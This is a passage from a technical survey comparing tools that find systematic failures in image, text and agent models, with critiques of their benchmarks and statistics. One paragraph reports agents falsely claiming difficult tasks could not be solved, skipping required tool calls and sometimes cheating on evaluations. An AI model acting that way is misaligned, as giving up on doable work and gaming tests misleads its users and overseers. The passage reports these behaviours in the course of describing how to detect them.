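| Embedding | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Embedding | SVM | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Sparse autoencoder | SVM | 83.0% | 1,000 |

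The best result used only 2% of the 12,504 available labels. But that neural network needed careful tuning, which normally requires more labelled data, so the method probably needs more than 250 labels in practice. Sparse autoencoder features improved the SVM, which needs little tuning, but made the neural network worse. The accuracies are also hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is. If 20% of comments belonged to it, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be 80% accurate.

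The number of labels needed also depended on the type of slice. An SVM trained on sparse autoencoder features could recognise comments about women or Christians, which tend to share words, after a few hundred labels. Accuracy on the "disagree" and "sad" slices hardly improved over the first 1,000 labels.

These experiments measured how well the classifier finds members of a slice that people had already defined, not whether a language model fails on that slice, so a developer would still have to calculate the performance gap. The method is most useful for tagging members of groups that are easier to recognise than to describe.

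### ProbeLLM: writing new questions

Active slice discovery needs a collection of existing examples, whereas ProbeLLM writes its own. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, avoid the hardest judging problems by restricting the tool to questions with definite answers. It works in five steps:

1. The tool asks the model under test questions from an existing benchmark and keeps some that it gets wrong as starting points.
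2. It chooses between a broad search and a narrow one. The broad search (Macro) groups the questions asked so far and prompts a language model for a topic unlike any of them. The narrow search (Micro) makes small changes to one question, such as replacing London and Montreal with two other cities.
3. The language model that writes the question also finds the reference answer, using web search or Python code where needed.
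4. The model under test answers, and GPT-5.2 judges whether its answer matches the reference.
5. After many rounds, GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each failure. The tool clusters the failures by question and error description together, so that two questions on the same topic can end up in different clusters if the model made different mistakes.

To decide which question to build on next, ProbeLLM gives each candidate a score:

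score = *p* + β × √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of the candidate's follow-up questions that the model got wrong, *n* is the number of follow-ups the candidate has had, and *N* is the same count for its parent in the search tree. The constant β sets how much weight the search gives to questions it has hardly explored. If *N* is 20 and β is 0.5, a question with six failures in ten follow-ups scores 0.87, and one with a single failure in two scores 1.11. The search therefore tries the second question next, although its failure rate so far is lower.

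A language model describes each cluster based on its most typical failures and some from its edges. Each edge case comes with the most similar question that the model being debugged answered correctly, which helps show where the failure stops. In one cluster, that model made small errors in multi-step calculations on 32-bit numbers that carried through to the final result.

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B got between 71% and 90% of the questions wrong, depending on the benchmark. Two earlier methods reached only 35% to 67% on the same model. Another experiment, with four benchmarks, compared generations of OpenAI's models:

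| Model | Average error rate | Clusters of failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 29% | 5 |

These rates do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the search, like AdaVision's, is designed to follow failures. The clusters seem coherent. When five annotators saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But between 32% and 51% of the failures, depending on the model, did not fit any cluster.

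### When the reference answer is wrong

If a reference answer is wrong, ProbeLLM counts a correct reply as a failure. The annotators judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. The other 6.4% matter more for better models, because they make up a larger share of the recorded failures. If 6.4% of all references are wrong and a model's answers never match them, about 8% of the recorded failures would be false for Llama-3.1-8B, which has an average error rate of 80%, and about 22% for GPT-5.2, which has an error rate of 29%.

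The search could make this worse by concentrating on questions that produce failures. If the question-writing model gets a formula wrong, the narrow search may generate a dozen variants with the same mistake in their reference answers. These variants would form a coherent cluster, and its description would wrongly attribute the mistake to the model being tested.

Changing the model that writes the questions gives some indirect evidence of the problem. The table shows average error rates over four benchmarks.

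| Model under test | Questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Questions by Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Huang and colleagues take these results as a sign that the tool works with different question writers. However, every model had more failures on questions from Llama-3.3-70B, the older and generally weaker of the two writers. Its questions may have been harder, or more of its reference answers may have been wrong. The increase in failures was smallest for Ministral, the weakest model, which fits the second explanation, because a wrong reference answer adds an error only where the model would have been right.

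The human check also has limits. The annotators were computer-science students, who might not notice a wrong answer in the GPT-5.2 cluster on a specialised topic in spectroscopy. The judge's decisions matched the annotators' perfectly, but the judge only compares a reply with the reference. Although the questions were restricted to those with definite answers, some have several good ones, such as the paper's example of a request to design a database for a public library.

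A developer should therefore have someone who knows the subject check the reference answers in a cluster before acting on it. The developer should also test the cluster's description on new questions, since the pattern may be due to chance. Checking the references is especially important before repairing the model. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models on a mixture of failures and correctly answered questions, rewarding answers that GPT-5.2 judged correct. Up to about 150 to 200 examples, this improved results on error-prone questions without lowering ordinary benchmark scores. If references in the mixture were wrong, the same training would reward wrong answers.

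### FailureAtlas: the smallest prompt that fails

With an image generator, a developer can start from a simple prompt and add one attribute at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this method in *FAILURE ATLAS* to look for the smallest combination of attributes that causes a failure. The team includes Muxi Chen and Qiang Xu, who also developed HiBug.

FailureAtlas has a vocabulary of 758 entities, such as "dog" and "table", and 437 attributes, such as "wooden" and "jumping". A language model rules out combinations that make no sense. The search tests each entity alone, then with one attribute, then with two, which gives about 7.36 million possible prompts.

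For each prompt, the generator makes 25 images. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL-72B then answers multiple-choice questions about the entity and each attribute in the image. If fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt, the prompt is an error slice, and the search skips every longer prompt that contains it, such as "a jumping dog" when "a dog" has already failed.

The table shows the results for two older generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL Turbo.

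| Prompt | SD 1.5: tested | SD 1.5: failed | SDXL Turbo: tested | SDXL Turbo: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity alone | 758 | 162 | 758 | 91 |
| One attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 | 150,170 | 108,111 |
| Two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 | 889,487 | 331,740 |
| Total | 439,467 | 247,430 | 1,040,415 | 439,942 |

SDXL Turbo has more error slices in total, although it is the better generator. It passed more of the short prompts, so the search went on to test many more long ones. Failure rates give a better comparison, and SDXL Turbo's are lower at all three levels.

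Some failures are easy to understand. For example, SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane when the prompt asked for a paper helicopter. In a smaller set of examples from newer generators, SD3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato instead of a pink one, although it could draw a purple one.

Skipping longer prompts assumes that extra attributes make an image harder to generate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that "a red strawberry" may be easier than "a strawberry", but consider such exceptions rare. Like Slice Finder's stopping rule, this rule can hide a more severe failure. If "dog" scores 79% and "jumping dog" would score 5%, only "dog" appears in the results.

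The judge's mistakes may matter more. Its answers agreed with people's 96% of the time for entities but only 84% or 86% for attributes (the paper gives both figures). Suppose the judge recognises a certain kind of lighting in only 60% of the images that show it. A perfect generator would then get an average of 78% on prompts with an entity and that lighting, just below the threshold. Every pairing of an entity with that lighting could fail, adding hundreds of false error slices.

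A few more entities fall below 80% accuracy by chance. A generator that draws an entity correctly 85% of the time would score below 80% in about 16% of tests with 25 images.

Chen and colleagues also looked for a cause of the failures in a sample of one million training examples for SD 1.5. The entities and attributes that the model drew badly were rarer on average than the others, but it also failed on some relatively common ones, such as badminton. The team did not test whether adding data would fix the failures on rare ones.

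The full search on SD 1.5 required about 11 million images. A developer who wants only some of the failures can train a small model during the search to predict which prompts will fail. With such a model, finding 10,000 error slices among the two-attribute prompts took about 12,500 tests.

### Finding the failing step in a transcript

Some agents now run for hours or days, according to NeurIPS's description of the 2026 workshop *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)*. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites averages of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens (words or parts of words) per run for coding agents.

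Suppose an agent misreads an error message at step 12 of 60 and spends the rest of the run changing the wrong file. The result "task failed" applies to all 60 steps, although the last 48 may be sensible responses to the earlier mistake. To group this run with similar ones, the developer has to trace the failure to the misread message at step 12.

Several tools use a language model to read the transcripts. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from the research organisation Transluce that searches a collection of runs for unexpected behaviour and faults in the agent's environment. On InterCode, a benchmark of computer tasks, it found agents trying to use software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. This is good evidence that the missing packages caused some of the failures, because the researchers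 changed only the packages.

On 3Blue1Brown's talent page, Transluce describes another case, in which GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below the older GPT-5 Codex on the benchmark Terminal-Bench. Docent showed that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. Transluce concludes that time-outs explain the lower score. Rerunning both models with a longer time limit would test this directly.

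Developers can also draw attributes for a slice search from transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute found that several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, stating in about 30% of their messages that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one every turn. A developer could tag each run for these behaviours and compare success rates.

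Even recorded successes need checking, because the agent may have cheated. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using AI tools to find such runs.

All these tools depend on a judge that can recognise the behaviour being studied. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* points out that even people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy, for example. According to Transluce's documentation, Docent now helps users turn a vague term like this into a detailed procedure for an AI judge, and lets them record their own judgements of particular runs. The AI Security Institute advises checking some of an automatic scanner's results before relying on it. These checks matter most for rare behaviour, where false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, as in the earlier helmet example.

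Other tools help people follow a run. *Transect* (2026) shows an agent's activities, recorded events and token use on one timeline, with links back to the transcript. AgentStepper works more like a conventional debugger. It shows the agent's exchanges with the language model beside its exchanges with tools, and summarises each message in a sentence. The developer can pause the run at any step, edit a prompt or tool call, and continue, to test directly whether that step caused the failure.

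Tests with users are scarce. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) notes how little research there is on how developers use debugging tools for teams of agents. Hutter and Pradel ran a study with 12 people, who worked either with AgentStepper or with raw logs and a viewer of their choice:

| Measure | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Score for understanding a run | 64% | 67% |
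| Success in finding bugs | 17% | 60% |
| Frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The improvement in finding bugs is large, but so few people took part that it reflects only a handful of solved tasks. The three-point difference in understanding could easily be due to chance. The bugs were also in the program that runs the agent, where pausing at each step is especially useful. A mistake in the language model's own reasoning may be harder to find, because the developer has to recognise that a plausible message is wrong.

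## Comparing and choosing debugging tools

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures, so researchers can't count how many of them a debugging tool finds. In most comparisons, they instead plant failures in a model and check whether the tool recovers them.

### How dcbench plants errors

HiBug's developers tested it on dcbench, a benchmark that they credit to the Domino paper. In that paper, Eyuboglu and colleagues describe how they build a test problem:

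1. They start with a dataset that has extra labels, such as CelebA's 40 attributes or ImageNet's hierarchy of categories. They choose one label for the model to predict and another to define the group on which it should fail.
2. They alter the data. For a rare case, they cut the group to between 1% and 10% of its class. For a spurious correlation, they select examples so that the two labels have a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8. For noisy labels, they corrupt 1% to 30% of the group's labels.
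3. They train a model on the result and keep the problem only if accuracy is more than 10 points lower on the group than on the other data.

The debugging tool receives the model, its predictions and the correct labels, but not the labels that define the planted group. It forms slices on a validation set. The researchers then score those slices on a separate test set by precision-at-10, the share of a slice's top ten examples that belong to the planted group.

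A tool usually returns several slices, and the measure counts only the best score among them. A developer with a real model would not know which slice scored best. The measure also ignores how much of the group the tool found, so ten correct photos score 1 whether the group has 20 members or 2,000.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test problems with planted slices: 984 with ordinary photos, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On rare and noisy-label slices in ordinary photos, its average precision-at-10 was 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method.

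### What planted errors leave out

A trained model also has failures that nobody planted. If a tool finds one of those instead, the test counts it as a miss, although the developer would want to know about it. To avoid this, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated models. For ordinary photos, the simulated predictions were right 40% of the time in the planted group and 75% of the time elsewhere, with the other errors scattered at random. This makes the scoring cleaner, but the predictions are randomly generated with one built-in failure, not produced by a trained model. Domino often scored higher on simulated models than on trained ones.

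The planted groups also come from existing labels, so each has a short name. A benchmark built from CelebA's attributes could not include a failure on vintage-looking photos or on a dumpster that looks like a truck. Such benchmarks favour tools that work with tags, because the right answer is always something like a tag. A high score therefore doesn't measure the share of a real model's failures that a tool would find. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, and advise them to keep running standard tests on representative, accurately labelled data.

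### HiBug's scores on dcbench

Chen and colleagues tested HiBug on only some of the problems. In the table, a partial match means giving the wrong tag for the right attribute ("female" when the planted feature was "male") or a narrower version of the rare case ("latte" for "coffee").

| Task | Problems available | Problems tested | Exact or partial match | Exact name or synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
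| Correlation above 0.7 | 880 | 457 | 84.9% | 72.6% |
| Correlation above 0.8 | 880 | 352 | 77.8% | 64.2% |
| Rare case | 118 | 99 | 80.8% | 66.6% |

For correlations, the same threshold determined which problems were included and which links HiBug reported. HiBug did worse at the higher threshold of 0.8, although the included correlations were stronger. Tagging mistakes may explain this, because they weaken the measured link between a feature and the predictions, so fewer links reach it.

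The 0.7 threshold removed 423 problems, nearly half of the total. If HiBug had failed on all of them, its exact-match rate would have been 38% instead of 72.6%. The rate for the full set is probably between the two. The filter for rare cases matters less. Chen and colleagues removed 19 problems in which the supposed rare case was not a type of the thing labelled, such as "menu" for the label "food". Even if HiBug had missed all 19, it would have named 56% of the rare cases exactly.

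The HiBug paper gives no false-alarm rate and states no penalty for reporting faults besides the planted one, so a tool that reported every tag as a fault would score very well. On the retail-product task, HiBug listed six rare cases, four of them colours, and the paper doesn't report checking each one.

Chen and colleagues ran HiBug again after repairing the lipstick classifier, which is the closest thing to a test on a healthy model. HiBug reported the gender correlation and two rare cases, "sad" and "pensive", before the repair, and only "sad" afterwards. So HiBug doesn't report gender for every lipstick classifier, but the correlation may have dropped only just below the threshold.

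A false-alarm rate would matter a great deal. If a company checked 100 models, 10 of which relied on gender, a tool that detects 85% of such faults would find eight or nine. If the tool also raised false alarms on 20% of the other 90 models, it would produce 18 wrong reports, and about two-thirds of its warnings would be false.

### Multiplying Domino's scores

Chen and colleagues could not run a direct comparison, so they used Domino's average precision-at-10 on correlations, which was 50%, and the share of the time it described them correctly, which was 41%. They suggest multiplying the two to get the probability that Domino gives the user correct feedback, which would be about 21%.

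Multiplying Domino's description rate by its 50% precision-at-10 is unfair to Domino. Precision-at-10 is the average share of correct images in a slice, so 50% doesn't mean that Domino finds half of the slices. The multiplication also seems to count bad slices twice, because Eyuboglu and colleagues measured the description rate as the percentage of all problems in which Domino's first phrase named the planted group.

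A fairer comparison would use the description rates alone:

| Planted fault | HiBug, exact name | Domino, first phrase | Domino, top ten phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 72.6% | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Rare case | 66.6% | 34.7% | 57.4% |

(The HiBug paper gives Domino 39% for rare cases, but in Domino's own paper that is the figure for noisy labels.)

HiBug still leads, but the two teams tested their tools on different sets of problems. Domino's results include correlations as weak as 0.2 in the data, and Eyuboglu and colleagues found weak faults particularly hard to detect. HiBug can report several faults for one model, so its results are arguably better compared with those for Domino's top ten phrases. HiBug may well be better at naming planted faults, but these figures can't show by how much.

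### AdaVision against Domino on new images

Testing on new images avoids some of these problems because it shows whether the model fails on the group a tool describes. Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with Domino this way, using six kinds of object and two ImageNet classifiers, ViT-H/14 and the weaker ResNet-50.

Domino clustered ImageNet's validation photos separately for each classifier. It wrote captions either by filling in templates with the language model BERT or by using the captioning model OFA. AdaVision's topics came from people who had tested only ViT-H/14. Each method supplied five descriptions per object. The researchers then measured failure rates on new web photos that matched each description.

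| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 failure rate | ResNet-50 failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Object's name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino with OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The averages for Domino exclude 61.6% of its BERT captions and 33.3% of its OFA captions. Gao and colleagues dropped these because they were nonsensical ("a photo of setup by banana") or missed the object (a caption about oranges and an apple for a slice of lemon images).

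Gao and colleagues describe Domino's failure rates as close to the baselines. For ViT-H/14, however, the rates are five to six times the rate for the object's name alone, though below the 11.5% measured on ImageNet's own photos. Domino's remaining captions described somewhat harder photos, but the performance gap was only 6 or 7 points, compared with 27 for AdaVision. A developer who wanted a gap of at least 20 points would have rejected the average Domino caption.

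AdaVision had some advantages over Domino. A person spent about 20 minutes on each object and could search LAION-5B, which also supplied the test photos. Domino used only ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 photos per class. At an error rate of 11.5%, Domino had about six errors per class, which is very few to divide into five slices.

These results seem to conflict with Johnson and colleagues' study, in which 73% of the hypotheses that students wrote from Domino's slices were correct. But that study used a ResNet-18 that made many more errors, so Domino had more to group. The students also wrote the descriptions themselves, and a person looking at 20 photos is unlikely to write "setup by banana". The tests also differed. Johnson and colleagues counted the hypotheses that passed a threshold on photos from the collection Domino had searched, whereas Gao and colleagues averaged failure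 rates on web photos. Domino's clusters can therefore be useful even when its captions are poor, and a developer who uses it should look at the photos and write the description by hand.

### GESD: failure groups defined by experts

Zhang and colleagues built the GESD benchmark from errors that real models had made. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on about 12,000 images of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three computer-vision researchers studied the pooled errors and defined 42 failure groups, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the groups and correcting their outlines.

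The table shows detection precision at 5, 10 and 20. Zhang and colleagues adapted FACTS and the original HiBug to the task, and ran both versions of HiBug with GPT-5.2 so that an outdated language model would not worsen their results.

| Tool | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS (adapted) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug (adapted) | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
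| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

GH-ESD and the better version of HiBug2 score almost the same on the top five examples, and GH-ESD's lead grows further down the list. Switching HiBug2 to Gemini, the language model that GH-ESD uses, made little difference. On segmentation, GH-ESD averaged 0.81, with perfect scores for eight groups and zero for one (surfboards on land). Zhang and colleagues give no segmentation scores for other tools.

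The tools differ more clearly in the number of slices they produced. GH-ESD produced 102 slices, 74% of which related to an expert-defined group, and covered 90% of those groups. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, only 36% of which were related, and covered 71% of the groups. A developer using HiBug2 would have had to sort through more than 2,300 unrelated slices. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged which slices were related, so its judgements may have been biased towards wording like its own.

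GESD is also cleaner than real data. Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the defined groups. All the remaining errors therefore belong to a known group, and a tool never has to distinguish systematic errors from scattered ones. The same team designed both the benchmark and the winning tool, so an independent test would be valuable.

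Older benchmarks are even less useful for ranking the newer tools. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues list a perfect precision-at-10 for Domino, FACTS and GH-ESD, but Konforti and colleagues measured 0.72 for Domino on the same dataset with a different kind of model. NICO++, a dataset of photos of animals, plants and routes in different settings, separates the tools better. When its planted correlation was strongest, Domino scored 0.27, FACTS 0.62 and GH-ESD 0.69.

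### What HiBug2's four users establish

HiBug2's user study is weak evidence even for the preference for HiBug2 over HiBug that all four participants expressed. The 95% confidence interval for the share of all practitioners who would prefer HiBug2 runs from about 40% to 100%, so the study can't establish that most would. The study also didn't compare HiBug2 with any tool other than HiBug.

### Choosing a tool

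In the HiBug2 paper, Chen and colleagues note that slice-discovery tools are hard to compare fairly because they work so differently, and they call for a shared benchmark. Until one exists, a developer's data and access to the model are a better guide to choosing a tool than scores from different papers.

The easiest check is to sort the errors by true label and prediction and look through them, so it makes sense to start there. This did better than Domino's clustering at finding correlations in ordinary photos. If the model is available only through an online service, Domino, HiBug and AdaVision can still work from its outputs, whereas gradient heatmaps and TCAV need access to its internals. For specialised data, the main obstacle may be getting a suitable auxiliary model. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one of their X-ray embeddings on 89,651 pairs of images and reports, and many developers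 have no comparable data.

A slower auxiliary model may not be worth the wait. Zhang and colleagues tried three models for matching images to hypotheses on NICO++. GPT-4o reached a precision-at-10 of 0.71 and took five minutes per 1,000 images. Qwen2.5-VL reached 0.69 in 10 seconds, and the much simpler SigLIP reached 0.51 in a tenth of a second, not counting the time to compute its embeddings.

The table lists what each tool needs, based on the data and settings researchers used to test it. The times come from different computers and cover different parts of the work, so they are only a rough guide.

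| Tool | Data | Labels needed | Access to the model | Human time | Computing time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SliceLine | Tables | Correct answer for each row | Errors only | Setting the size weight, reading the list | Up to 68 seconds on census data |
| HiBug | Photos (classification) | Class labels | Predictions, plus training data to identify rare cases | Writing one question, choosing attributes | About 1 second to search 20,000 tagged images; tagging takes longer |
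| HiBug2 | Photos (classification, detection, pose) | Labels for the task | Predictions | Sorting hundreds or thousands of slices | About half an hour for 10,000 images, plus GPT fees |
| Domino | Photos, X-rays, brain recordings | Class labels | Predictions | Supplying phrases, checking captions | Thousands of text pairs to train an embedding for specialised data |
| CB-SLICE | Photos (classification) | Class and concept labels | Full access to a concept bottleneck model | Choosing the number of slices | Training a concept bottleneck model, if there isn't one |
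| AdaVision | Photos (classification, detection, captioning) | None at the start | Outputs | 15 to 20 minutes per object or scene | Under a second to update its sorting after each round |
| GH-ESD | Photos (detection, segmentation, classification) | Boxes, outlines or class labels | Predictions | None required; users can select hypotheses | About 10 seconds to match 1,000 images |
| UNMASK | Text (classification) | Labelled training examples | Label probabilities | Judging which features are spurious | About $10 for patterns and edits |
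| ProbeLLM | Questions with definite answers | Benchmark questions with answers | Answers | Checking the reference answers | Language-model fees for writing and judging questions |
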